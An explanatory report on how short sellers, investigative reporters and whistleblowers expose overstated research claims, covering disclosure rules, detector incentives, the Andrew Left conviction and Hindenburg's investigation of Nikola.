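# Short sellers, investigative journalists and whistleblowers as detectors of overstated research and development

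## What counts as overstated research progress, and who outside a company can expose it

Companies that develop new technology describe their progress to investors, customers and the press long before anyone outside can use the result. They overstate that progress when they claim that a technology works, or has reached a certain stage, and their own evidence does not support the claim. Auditors and regulators catch some overstatements, but outsiders and dissenting staff exposed several of the best-known ones, including those at the truck maker Nikola and the blood-testing company Theranos.

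Which of these people can expose overstated research at an artificial intelligence (AI) company, and how quickly, depends partly on whether the company's shares trade on an exchange. Two large developers listed their shares in 2026, SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) in June and Anthropic in November. OpenAI remains privately held.

### Overstatement, forecast, error and accounting fraud

Suppose a battery start-up's best cell survives 200 charging cycles in the company's laboratory, but the chief executive tells investors that it survives 1,000. She has overstated the research, because her claim is about the cell's present performance and the company's test records contradict it.

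If she had said that she expected a 1,000-cycle cell by 2029, she would have been making an optimistic forecast. It might be foolish, but nobody could check it against a test record today. An official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, made this distinction in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), saying that innovators must tell investors the truth about "what their technology can do today", and not only what they hope for. The distinction is easy to blur. "We are on track for 1,000 cycles" sounds like a prediction, but it also describes current progress, and it is false if every recent prototype has failed at 200.

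The U.S. Code also protects a company from liability in investor lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits this protection to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public.

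Now suppose a faulty laboratory counter logged 1,000 cycles when the cell had completed only 200, and the chief executive repeated the figure in good faith. Her claim is just as false, but it matches the evidence the company had, so it is an honest error. It becomes an overstatement if she keeps quoting 1,000 after an engineer tells her about the fault.

Accounting fraud misstates a company's finances. If the start-up records $5 million in revenue for cells it never shipped, its accounts are fraudulent even if the cell performs as the chief executive says.

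Overstatement is a wider category than fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 614 cases of alleged fraud at US start-ups with venture capital backing, explains that proving fraud requires a misrepresentation that was material (important enough to matter to an investor's decision), that somebody relied on, and that the speaker intended to deceive with. An executive who never asked the engineers for their results can overstate progress without that intent. Of the 124 cases in the study that the SEC brought, 70% involved misstatements about finances and 24% misstatements about products. Companies may lie about money more often, or investigators may find money easier to check.

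### Why outsiders struggle to check a research claim

A false research claim may leave no evidence outside the company, unlike a false revenue figure, which can be contradicted, for example, by a customer who never placed the order. Once a product is on sale, buyers can test it and rivals can take it apart. While a technology is still in the laboratory, outsiders see it mainly through demonstrations, and the company chooses the equipment, the conditions and often which of several attempts to show.

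Companies also keep their methods secret, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. Honest and dishonest firms alike refuse to explain how a new cell works, so an investor can infer very little from a refusal. The people making claims about the cell have the test logs and internal emails that would show whether those claims are true. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2021) describes some of the largest privately held companies as growing amid "extreme information asymmetry", meaning that insiders know far more than the people who buy the shares.

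Waiting for results is a slow way to detect overstatement, because honest research often fails too. Dyck and colleagues point out that with novel and complex technologies, it is hard to separate the effects of deception from those of technical or market risk. A start-up that misses its launch date by two years looks much the same from outside whether its engineers hit an unexpected problem or its chief executive lied about the technology. An outsider who wants to know sooner needs a person with access to the records or a visible fact that does not fit the claim, such as an empty field where the company says it has a factory.

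### Short sellers, reporters and whistleblowers

A detector is a person or organisation that finds and discloses an overstatement without being employed to certify the claim. The three kinds that matter most for research claims are short sellers, investigative journalists and whistleblowers.

A short seller profits when a share price falls. She borrows shares, typically from a brokerage firm, and sells them at once. Later she buys the same number back and returns them. In the example in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales, a share falls from $60 to $40. For 100 shares, with an invented $100 in interest on the loan, the sums are:

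1. The short seller borrows 100 shares and sells them at $60, which brings in $6,000.
2. The price falls to $40, and she buys 100 shares for $4,000.
3. She returns the shares to the lender and pays the $100 in interest.
4. Her profit is $6,000 − $4,000 − $100 = $1,900.
5. Had the price risen to $80, she would have paid $8,000 for the shares and lost $2,100.

Someone who buys a share can lose only what she paid for it, but a short seller's loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. Many short sellers never explain their reasons in public, and their bets appear only in the short interest, the number of a company's shares sold short, usually given as a proportion of those available to trade. An activist short seller acts as a detector by publishing the case against a company after taking a short position. The vast majority of short sales are legal, according to the SEC, but it is illegal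 to drive down a share's price to induce others to trade. Short selling requires a share that somebody is willing to lend, so in practice short sellers target listed companies.

Investigative reporters don't need shares to trade, so they can pursue a privately held company as readily as a listed one. They interview current and former staff, collect documents and court files, and put their findings to the company before they publish. A news organisation that gets a story wrong faces legal liability and damage to its reputation. Dyck and colleagues cite those pressures, along with fact-checking, as reasons to count press allegations as credible signs of fraud in their start-up data. Reporters' main difficulty is access, since the best evidence usually comes from somebody who has worked inside the company.

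A whistleblower is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who reports wrongdoing to an authority, a reporter or the public. Whistleblowers often start with the evidence that other detectors spend months looking for, because they ran the failed test or read the email about it. When the victim is the US government, they may be able to bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues over the fraud and keeps part of any money recovered. They can lose their careers for speaking up. Many exposures involve more than one kind of detector, as when an engineer gives test logs to a newspaper or a short seller.

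### The people whose job is to check

Auditors, regulators and boards of directors have a duty to check on companies, but that duty seldom includes finding out whether a technology works.

An auditor certifies financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* requires the auditor to read the other information in a document that contains audited accounts and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with them, but the auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" it. The PCAOB's *AI 20*, an official interpretation of AS 2710, applies the same limit to management's statements about its own financial controls when nobody has engaged the auditor to examine them. If the battery start-up listed its shares and printed "1,000 cycles" in its annual report, the auditor could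 read the claim, see no conflict with the accounts and leave it unchecked.

Regulators have stronger powers but many companies to watch. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, and found that no single kind of detector accounted for more than 20% of them. A 2007 National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early draft, published under the same title and covering 230 cases, puts the SEC's share at under 6%. The share for all official checkers, which adds external auditors and industry regulators, was just over 35%. It rose after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but only to slightly more than half of the cases. These figures cover corporate fraud in general, and there is little reason to expect official checkers to do better on research claims, which auditors may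 leave unchecked.

A board of directors can demand the test logs, so it is better placed than any outsider to detect overstated progress. But founders often control the board. In a study of start-ups, Dyck and colleagues found founder control in about half of their observations. Founder-controlled start-ups were 88% more likely to commit fraud, as measured by lawsuits and press allegations, than those where investors held or shared control. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same firm at different times, so it does not come merely from dishonest founders starting a different sort of company.

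### What listed companies must disclose and private ones need not

Companies whose shares trade on a public exchange are called listed, and all others are privately held. Before it first sells shares to the public, a US company files with the SEC a registration statement (Form S-1) that includes audited accounts and a description of its business. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), it must then file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a report on Form 8-K after certain events, often within four business days. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the financial information and some of the other contents. All these filings go into a public database.

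A detector can compare the dated statements in these filings with other evidence. The filings also contain clues, since a company must report when a director or senior officer leaves and when it changes auditor. But the SEC's examples of events that trigger a Form 8-K do not include a failed experiment, and a listed company can keep most of its laboratory results private.

Companies may soon file reports less often. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. According to Behar's *A one-person quorum* (2026), the SEC, now down to two of its five members, also plans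 a sweeping rewrite of Regulation S-K, the core rules on what public companies must tell investors. Behar's article is an opinion piece that opposes both changes.

Privately held companies file far less. Many raise money under exemptions that require only a short notice, Form D, and one common exemption requires no filing at all. The SEC warns investors that reliable information about such companies may be scarce, which makes it easier for fraudsters to spread false information about them. Even a large private company may not have to report regularly. One with more than $10 million in assets must start reporting once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or once 500 of the holders are not accredited investors (people who meet tests of wealth or expertise). But the SEC lets companies leave out of this count employees who received their shares as pay, so a company with thousands of employee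 shareholders can stay below the threshold.

Lying to investors is illegal in either case. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits any untrue statement of a material fact "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security", in the wording of the eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. It also prohibits omitting a material fact if that makes a statement misleading. The battery company may therefore say nothing about cycle life, but if it advertises 1,000 cycles under gentle conditions, it must also disclose that the cell fails at 200 in normal use. The rule also covers shares in private companies. When the SEC charged Theranos, a private company, an enforcement director stressed that being non-public or at the development stage does not exempt a company. The complaints covered product demonstrations and media articles as well as presentations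 to investors.

Enforcement differs more between listed and private companies than the rule does. Much of the enforcement against listed companies comes through securities class actions, in which many shareholders sue together, but these have largely been absent from the private market, as Elizabeth Pollman writes in a summary of *Private Company Lies* (2021). Fewer than 3% of the class actions that Dyck and colleagues collected involved private firms. Courts presume that anyone who buys a widely traded share relies on its market price, and so on any false statement that the price reflects. Private shares have no such price, so each investor must prove that she personally relied on the lie, which makes it very hard to sue as a group. Pollman's preferred remedy is more enforcement by the SEC, which does not have to prove reliance.

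### Five dates in the life of an overstatement

Five dates make it possible to compare the speed of different cases:

1. **First false claim:** the company first states something about its technology that its own evidence does not support.
2. **First internal objection:** an employee, contractor or partner first tells the company that the claim is wrong.
3. **Exposure:** somebody first makes public specific evidence that the claim is false. A rumour or a general expression of doubt does not count.
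4. **First official action:** an authority takes its first known step, such as opening an investigation or filing charges.
5. **Final outcome:** the matter ends, for example in a conviction, a settlement or an acquittal.

The detection lag is the time from the first false claim to exposure. Suppose the battery company's chief executive first claims 1,000 cycles in March 2021, and an engineer objects by email that June. A newspaper prints the test logs in September 2023, the SEC sues in February 2024, and the company settles in 2026. The detection lag is 30 months, 27 of them after the engineer's email. A long gap between an internal objection and exposure suggests that insiders had evidence but no safe or quick way to get it out of the company. When most of the lag comes before anyone objects, it is more likely that few insiders had all the relevant information. The dates of the first false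 claim and the first internal objection usually come from court files and internal documents that become public only after exposure, so detection lags are known only for overstatements that somebody caught.

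## What each detector gains, risks and can see

Someone who suspects a company of overstating its research has to decide whether exposing it is worth the trouble. A short seller hopes for a trading profit, a whistleblower may collect part of a government penalty, and a reporter mostly earns a reputation. These rewards, and the expense and risk of pursuing them, largely determine which companies get a close look.

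### The short seller's expected profit

An activist short seller pays for her research before she knows whether it will lead anywhere. She can estimate in advance what she stands to make:

expected profit = position × (chance of being right × fall − chance of being wrong × rise − borrowing cost) − fixed costs

The short seller's position is the value of the shares she sells short. The fall, the rise and the borrowing cost are fractions of that value, and the fixed costs are what she spends on research and lawyers.

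Suppose the battery start-up that claims 1,000 charging cycles has listed its shares, and a short seller takes a $10 million position. These figures are invented:

1. She sees a 70% chance that she is right and the price falls 40%. That is worth 0.7 × 40% = 28% of her position.
2. She sees a 30% chance that she is wrong and the price rises 20%, which costs her 0.3 × 20% = 6%.
3. Borrowing the shares for a year costs 5%, so she expects to make 28% − 6% − 5% = 17%, or $1.7 million.
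4. Research and lawyers cost $0.8 million, which leaves $0.9 million.

If the start-up is still private, nobody will lend the short seller its shares, so she can't short it. The research still costs $0.8 million, and she loses all of it. She has no financial reason to start the research unless she can bet against the start-up indirectly, such as by shorting a listed company that owns a large stake in it.

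By the same arithmetic, she can't profitably short many listed companies. At an expected return of 17%, she needs a position of about $4.7 million to cover her fixed costs, and a very small company may not have that much stock available to borrow. At a very large company, the lie may affect too little of the share price. If the battery business made up 3% of a big carmaker's value, its total collapse would take only 3% off the carmaker's shares, which is less than the cost of borrowing them. Short sellers may therefore have little reason to expose even a blatant lie about a side project at a very large company.

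A short seller can read filings, patents and court records, visit a factory, buy the product and interview former employees. She seldom sees test logs unless an insider hands them over. She can bet against a company without proof, since a 70% chance of being right is good enough, but she needs firmer evidence once she publishes and has to persuade other investors.

A short seller may also have a reason to wait. *The Long-Term Effects of Short Selling and Negative Activism* (Molk and Partnoy, 2022) studied companies that activist short sellers had publicly accused. Counting each company equally, the shares had beaten the market by about 1% a month over the three years before the campaign, and they tended to climb just before it began. Molk and Partnoy took this last climb as a sign that the activists had already built their case and were waiting for a price high enough to justify the costs.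 If so, the delay was expensive for investors who bought in the meantime.

### Why being right may not pay

In economics, arbitrage is trading that profits from a wrong price and corrects it in the process. In the textbook account, traders who learn that a company's research is fake will short its shares until the price reflects the truth. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that this correction can fail because the specialists who spot wrong prices mostly trade with other people's money.

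In their argument, a fund manager shorts an overpriced share and the price rises further, so the fund shows a loss. Its clients can't tell whether the manager is early or mistaken, so they judge by results and withdraw their money. The manager then has to close the position just when the share is most overpriced and the bet looks most attractive. A manager who expects this bets less in the first place, and the share stays overpriced for longer.

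Short sellers are especially exposed to this because their brokers demand more collateral as the price rises. A short seller who gives up has to buy shares, which pushes the price higher and can force others out. Traders call this chain reaction a short squeeze. *How Can Bad News Increase Price* finds that the share price initially rises in about 30% of public short attacks. About half of those rises fully reverse over the following quarter, which is consistent with squeezes, rather than good news about the company, having driven many of them.

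Short sellers may find it hard to profit even when a share price eventually falls. Molk and Partnoy describe a campaign by James Chanos's short-selling firm, Kynikos Associates, against the coffee company Keurig Green Mountain. Chanos doubted the company's plan to expand into single-serve cold drinks. The bet took about a year to start paying off. Seven months later, a buyer offered to take Keurig private, and much of the gain disappeared.

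Small changes to the battery example show how fragile the expected profit is:

| Change to the example | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| No change | $0.9 million |
| The chance of being right is 55%, not 70% | $0 |
| The outcome takes three years, at 5% a year in borrowing costs | −$0.1 million |
| In a quarter of the cases where she is right, the price first rises 50% and forces her out | −$0.7 million |
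| The company is private, so the position is zero | −$0.8 million |

The three-year wait matters most for research claims, because a company with no product can keep postponing its launch without reporting any figures that would disprove its claims. Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian (2016) see such waits as the reason some short sellers publish their evidence. A trader who can't wait for the price to correct itself can give her evidence to other investors and let them sell.

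### Do short sellers profit from false accusations?

A short seller can profit from a false report if it frightens enough shareholders to push the price down and the short seller closes the position quickly. Companies call this "short and distort", the reverse of "pump and dump", in which promoters talk a share up before selling it. Prominent short sellers answer that they do thorough research and help keep companies honest, according to Reuters' *Short & distort*.

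In *Short and Distort* (2020), the Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts tested the complaint on articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their views on shares, many under pen names. Mitts expected the pen names to matter because an author who can drop a discredited name has little to lose by lying.

Mitts began with 14,730 articles recommending short positions between 2010 and 2017. He removed articles that appeared within a week of another about the same company. He also removed articles about companies worth less than $2 billion, because their prices swing too much to show a clear pattern. This left 4,785 articles. Three paid workers looked at each author's profile, and Mitts generally treated the author as pseudonymous only if all three agreed that the profile identified nobody. He then matched pseudonymous articles with articles by named authors about companies of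 similar size, profit, industry and volatility, which gave him a sample of 2,900.

Adjusted for general market movements, prices fell by about 1% around publication in both groups, but they partly recovered after the pseudonymous articles. The average target of those articles was 1.06% below its expected level two days after publication and 0.73% below after five days, a reversal of about 31%. Mitts found no such reversal for named authors.

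Mitts also looked at put options, contracts that gain value when a share falls, and call options, which gain value when it rises. Demand for puts jumped around the publication of pseudonymous articles, and the timing of the data indicates that somebody was buying them the day before. From the second to the fifth day, as prices recovered, demand for calls overtook demand for puts. Only the author, people the author had tipped off and possibly the website's editors could have known that an article was coming. He could not see who placed the trades, but innocent mistakes by authors would not explain them.

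One of his examples is Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. In November 2016 an author called SkyTides accused its chief executive of encouraging improper sales practices and wrote of "evidence" that the company had paid off a whistleblower. The evidence was that a former employee appeared to have settled a lawsuit and that a court had sealed some of the documents. The shares fell about 7% in two days but recovered within four trading days of the article. Such an article would be difficult to sue over because it carefully reports allegations without asserting that they are true.

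Investors who keep falling for this need not be stupid. Mitts explains why with a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which readers update their trust in an author after every prediction. Suppose that readers give a new author a 50% chance of being honest, that an honest author is right 90% of the time, and that a dishonest one is right only 10% of the time. After one wrong prediction, the chance that the author is honest drops to

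(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

A second wrong prediction lowers it to about 1%, and readers stop listening. But if the author returns under a new pen name, readers are back at 50%. As this predicts, Mitts found that reversals clustered around authors who had no history or a good one, and that pseudonymous authors were more likely to disappear once prices stopped responding to them.

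Journalists usually quote the study's figure of $20.1 billion in mispricing. Mitts calculated how much more sellers would have received over five trading days if they had sold at the price on the fifth day after publication. The total averages about $11.7 million for each of 1,720 pseudonymous articles, at companies worth an average of $51 billion. As Mitts describes it, the calculation uses actual prices, so it would also count any general rise in the market over those days. He notes that the sum is a transfer between traders. The cost to the market comes from dealers widening the gap between buying and selling prices to protect themselves against people who know more than they do.

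The study also provides little evidence about small companies, where many unproven technologies are found. Before matching, 7% of the pseudonymous articles were about drug, biotechnology and other life science companies, compared with 3% of those by named authors. The data cannot show whether this is because pen names protect knowledgeable insiders in these fields or because they attract manipulators to shares that move sharply on rumours.

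Mitts discloses that he consults on legal matters related to short-and-distort campaigns. The Japan Times (2022) reported that in August 2018, weeks after he released his analysis, he contacted Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had plunged after an anonymous post about its solvency. He told the newspaper that he is not opposed to short selling and that "it's important to have bears".

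The main reply comes from following the accused companies' share prices for longer than a week. Molk and Partnoy collected 825 public reports that well-known and pseudonymous activists published against 573 companies between 2009 and 2016. Share prices fell about 7% relative to the market in the three trading days around the report, and the average gap widened to 22% over the following year. On average the shares were still trailing the market years later, with a shortfall of about 0.7% a month over the first three years when every company was weighted equally.

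Companies whose accusers alleged accounting fraud, pyramid schemes and similar misconduct did worse, trailing by about 1.3% a month. Those allegations do not include claims that a drug or product did not work, which are the closest to overstated research. Accused companies also faced more investor lawsuits and regulatory action. Insulet and another company attacked by the author SkyTides did well in the long run, but two of SkyTides' other targets suffered lasting declines.

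These results make it hard to believe that activist short selling is mostly manipulation. If it were, the typical target's share price would recover. But the results do not show that the typical accusation was true, since a share can be overpriced for reasons unrelated to the accusation. A short seller's report may even cause the decline by scaring off customers and lenders. This is a serious possibility for a company whose research still needs years of funding, because it can run out of money before it can prove its accuser wrong. Molk and Partnoy concede that their evidence cannot rule out such damage. They also suspect that activists publish only their better cases, which would make the results look more favorable to short sellers.

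The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mitts found that share prices partly recovered within a week after articles by authors nobody could identify, but even then most of the fall remained. Molk and Mitts were also among the twelve law professors who petitioned the SEC in 2020 to act against short sellers who publish a report and then rapidly close their positions without having disclosed that they intended to.

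### The conviction of Andrew Left

That practice led to the most important criminal case against an activist short seller. Andrew Left founded Citron Research, whose reports and social media posts regularly moved share prices. US prosecutors charged him in July 2024. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others.

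Left would build a position, publish a dramatic opinion, and close the position as soon as the price moved, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. He often placed the closing orders before publishing. He also used options that expired within five days, which seems inconsistent with expecting the price to fall much further over the following months. Prosecutors put his profits at more than $21 million and accused him of hiding his dealings with hedge funds that traded alongside him.

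The government did not need to show that Left's reports were false. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, acknowledges that regulators later pursued fraud cases against some of the companies he had criticised. Prosecutors argued that he told half-truths. They said that when he disclosed a short position and gave a target far below the current price, he implied that he meant to stay short, and he left out his plan to buy the shares back within hours. Left had published a disclaimer saying that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors replied that he already knew he would.

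Left argued before the trial that forcing a commentator to reveal trading plans violates free speech rights, and that his readers lost no property because they got the shares or money they had traded for. The court rejected both arguments. His sentencing was set for August 31, 2026. He faced a maximum of 25 years in prison and had told Semafor that he would appeal. The SEC has brought a parallel civil case against him and Citron.

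Other short sellers have responded by disclosing more. Muddy Waters, Carson Block's firm, used to warn readers that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position once a report was out. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026) reports that the firm has added "possibly all". Block calls this the "Left Disclosure" and thinks the judge's instruction on half-truths was wrong. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter publisher who watched most of the trial, concluded that the government dislikes the whole practice of taking a large position, publishing and quickly closing the position.

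Disclosure is easy, and a short seller who states her plans plainly ought to be safer than Left was. But readers may give her prediction less weight if she is already closing her position. If she holds it for longer, she faces the squeezes and borrowing costs that can make a correct bet lose money. Some investors who fund activist short sellers told Institutional Investor that they were waiting for the outcome of an appeal before deciding whether to continue.

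The verdict also gives accused companies a way to fight back when they cannot show that a report is wrong. Fenwick advises technology and life science companies to record suspicious trading around clinical trial results and product launches, and to keep evidence for lawsuits or referrals to the authorities. Companies make their biggest research claims at those times, and honest sceptics have the most reason to speak then. In the battery example, $0.9 million in extra legal bills would wipe out the expected profit.

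Legal pressure doesn't explain every departure. Hindenburg Research, which published the case against the truck maker Nikola, closed in January 2025, six months after Left's indictment and well before his conviction. Its founder, Nate Anderson, wrote that no particular threat or health problem lay behind the decision, and that the work had taken over his life. Even a productive firm with a small staff can depend on one person's willingness to continue.

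### What a whistleblower can win and lose

If the engineer who ran the failed tests reports the false 1,000-cycle claim to the SEC, she may receive an award under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when a whistleblower voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The awards cover frauds on shareholders of both private and listed companies.

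Few tips lead to a payment. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers, according to its report to Congress. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, because the SEC has to investigate, win or settle its case and collect the money before it pays.

The engineer could also bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, but only if the company deceived the US government and not just private investors. A successful whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. The company owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties. If the army had paid $5 million for worthless cells, the recovery could reach $15 million before penalties. If the government took over the case, the engineer would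 receive $2.25 million to $3.75 million of that.

She has to weigh these rewards against the risk to her career. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82% of the cases where they could identify the employee who exposed a fraud, that person was dismissed, left under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. In a specialised field, the few other employers who need her skills may have heard about her too. She may also own shares in the company she is about to damage. At a private start-up, she often can't sell them beforehand, and she may forfeit any she has not yet earned if she loses her job.

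Suppose that speaking up would cost her two years' salary at $200,000 a year and $1 million in shares, or $1.4 million in all. If the SEC collected $20 million and gave her 20%, she would receive $4 million, so she would need a 35% chance of that outcome to break even. With a 10% chance, her expected award would be $400,000, and reporting would leave her $1 million worse off on average. These figures are also invented, but they show why many people who know about a false claim stay quiet or just resign. Some speak out anyway, out of conscience, anger or fear that the product will hurt somebody, though rewards appear to bring more employees forward.

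The law protects whistleblowers unevenly. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who first raises the problem with her manager, as most conscientious employees would, must rely on other laws if the manager fires her. Confidentiality agreements cannot lawfully stop her from going to the SEC. She takes a greater legal risk if she gives documents to a newspaper, and she cannot get an SEC award for the newspaper's story alone.

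Employees also miss overstatements because few of them see both the results and the sales pitch. An engineer may know that the cells fail at 200 cycles but not what the chief executive tells investors in private. The finance staff hear the pitch but would not recognise a bad test log. Others know both and persuade themselves that the next prototype will make the claim true. None of them can receive an SEC award if the company is too small for sanctions to reach $1 million, even if its investors lost everything.

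### What a reporter can win and lose

A reporter needs a story that readers will care about, but doesn't need the company to have traded shares or face a possible fine. Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that reputation is generally a weak incentive for exposing fraud, except for journalists in large cases. An obscure battery company with 30 employees could mislead its investors for years without attracting a reporter, though even a modest deception would be newsworthy if its founder were famous.

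The newspaper pays for the investigation but captures little of its value. If two reporters on $150,000 a year spend six months on a story, their salaries alone come to $150,000, and they may find nothing they can print. If they succeed, rival outlets can repeat the findings the same morning. Investors who sell in time may save millions and pay the newspaper no more than the price of a subscription.

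Libel law adds to the risk. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a standard called actual malice. Mitts, in a post that LexBlog republished, says that a public company may count as a public figure, which makes it difficult for companies to win defamation suits against short sellers. Reporters benefit from the same rule. A private start-up that has stayed out of the public eye may face an easier standard. In England, the publisher generally has to prove that a damaging statement is true. A wealthy company that loses its case can still impose years of legal bills on the defendant.

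Sometimes the authorities side with the company. When the *Financial Times* published allegations of fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that would collapse in 2020, the financial regulator BaFin first went after the newspaper, as Molk and Partnoy recount. Short sellers of Wirecard's stock had been questioning its accounts, which made it easy to portray the reporters as part of a scheme to push down the price.

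The reporter needs an employee to supply the test logs and, because she usually lacks the expertise to judge them alone, an outside scientist to check whether the employee has interpreted them correctly. She must also consider each source's motives, since a disgruntled engineer, a competitor and a short seller may all bring her accurate documents for selfish reasons. If no insider will take the risk of helping her, she may have a well-founded suspicion but nothing that her editor or the newspaper's lawyers will let her publish.

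## Nikola: a short seller working with insiders

Several insiders at the truck maker Nikola did take that risk, though years after they first saw the evidence. One of them earned $600,000 from a short seller's bet against the company.

Trevor Milton founded Nikola in 2015 to build long-haul trucks that would pollute less than diesel ones. The first model, the Nikola One, was to have electric motors and a natural gas turbine to recharge the batteries. In August 2016 the company announced that the truck would use a hydrogen fuel cell instead of the turbine. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen and gives off only water.

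### What the engineers saw in 2016

Paul Lackey and Bob Simpson worked on the truck's electric drive at EVDrive, a small Oregon firm. They told The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Bad Bets* that when they visited Nikola in early 2016, their parts were in a corner of the warehouse, still on their shipping pallets. The hydrogen announcement baffled them. Lackey asked some of Nikola's engineers about the plan, and they said they weren't working on anything related to hydrogen.

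Milton unveiled the truck on December 1, 2016, and told the audience that it "fully functions and works". He added that a chain on the seats would stop anyone from driving it off the stage. According to the Department of Justice's later indictment of Milton, the truck had no gears or motors, and its lights and screens ran on an external battery and a power cord. Simpson had volunteered to plug in the cord.

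Milton later said that 35 people had worked on the truck. Many of them must have known that it couldn't drive, yet the press did not report the missing parts until June 2020. In the meantime, on January 25, 2018, Nikola posted a video, "Nikola One in Motion", in which the truck sped along a desert road. Milton also helped the company raise more than $1 billion in private offerings, according to the SEC.

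### Bloomberg's story and the rising share price

Nikola went public by merging with VectoIQ, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own, created to take a private company public by merging with it. The two companies announced the merger on March 3, 2020, and Nikola's shares began trading under its own name on June 4. Within a week, Nikola, which had never sold a truck, had a market value of more than $34 billion, higher than Ford's.

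On June 17 Bloomberg News, drawing on people who knew the prototype, reported that the Nikola One had been inoperable at its unveiling. The report exposed Milton's 2016 claim about three and a half years after he made it.

The article did not alarm investors. Milton conceded that the truck had not driven under its own power, but said Nikola had removed the motors and gears for safety. He accused the reporter, Ed Ludlow, of lying, and the company threatened a libel suit, according to FreightWaves' *Nikola’s Milton scraps with startup’s media critics*. He then texted a director: "Share value went up after my response." Prosecutors later described the article as accurate.

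Milton's answer probably worked because shareholders could not check it. The story concerned one old prototype, and removing the motors from an untested truck before letting a crowd near it sounds like a sensible precaution. To damage the company, somebody had to show that his answer was false or that the truck was one deception among many.

### Hindenburg's evidence, item by item

*Little Big Shorts* (Warner, 2020) traces the investigation to a tip that the short seller Nate Anderson received in the summer of 2020. The tipster put him in touch with two of Nikola's former business partners, who gave him text messages, emails and photographs. Anderson ran Hindenburg Research with four other people and traded with his own money. He built up his short position over the summer as he became convinced of the case against Nikola. Hindenburg published its 67-page report, *Nikola*, on September 10,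 2020, 98 days after the company's listing. The report opened by disclosing the short position.

The most famous accusation was that Nikola had filmed the "in motion" video by towing the truck up a hill and letting it roll down. Hindenburg's direct evidence was a text exchange with a former employee, who relayed what Nikola's chief engineer had said. This was hearsay from an unnamed source, and Anderson wanted firmer evidence. He compared the video frame by frame with Google Street View and traced the scenery to a straight stretch of road in Utah with a 3% slope. An investigator drove a Honda SUV to the top, put it in neutral and let it roll. It reached 56 miles an hour and rolled for about 2.1 miles.

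The slope was easily steep enough for this. Over two miles, a 3% slope drops about 97 metres. Without friction or air resistance, a vehicle rolling from rest would reach √(2 × 9.81 × 97) ≈ 44 metres per second, or just under 100 miles an hour. The road test showed that the video could have been filmed using a truck with no motor, but Hindenburg still depended on the text messages to show that Nikola's truck had simply been rolling downhill.

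They turned out to be right. According to the indictment, Nikola towed the truck up the hill three times while filming a commercial for another company, and taped its door to keep it from falling off. Milton then had an employee cut the footage into Nikola's own video. He had described the coasting to Bloomberg in a June interview, and Bloomberg News released the recording two years later with its article *Nikola Founder's First Fuel Cell Semi Truck Lacked a Fuel Cell*.

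For the 2016 unveiling, Hindenburg had a photograph of a cable running up through the stage into the truck, and an explanation from someone who had worked on the project. This was much better evidence than the text messages, because the explanation was first-hand and readers could look at the photograph themselves. It also undermined Milton's safety excuse. He might have removed the motors as a precaution, but a complete truck with charged batteries should not need a cable to light up its screens.

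Hindenburg had weaker evidence for its claim about Bosch, the German engineering company that was helping Nikola develop its trucks. Milton had said on a podcast in July 2020 that five trucks of a later model, the Tre, were "coming off the assembly line right now" in Ulm, Germany. Hindenburg telephoned a Bosch spokesman on September 9, the day before publication, and he replied, "No they are not ready yet." In its list of main findings, Hindenburg overstated this as confirmation that Bosch hadn't made any trucks at all. According to Work Truck, Bosch responded that the report had taken its employee out of context and that he had been talking about Bosch's own projects. In September, Nikola released photographs of trucks under construction at what it said was the Ulm plant, as reported in The Green Car Guy's *Short Seller Slams Nikola as 'Intricate Fraud'*. Those photographs don't prove what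 was on the line in July. The five groups of false statements in the indictment do not include Milton's claim about the Tre trucks.

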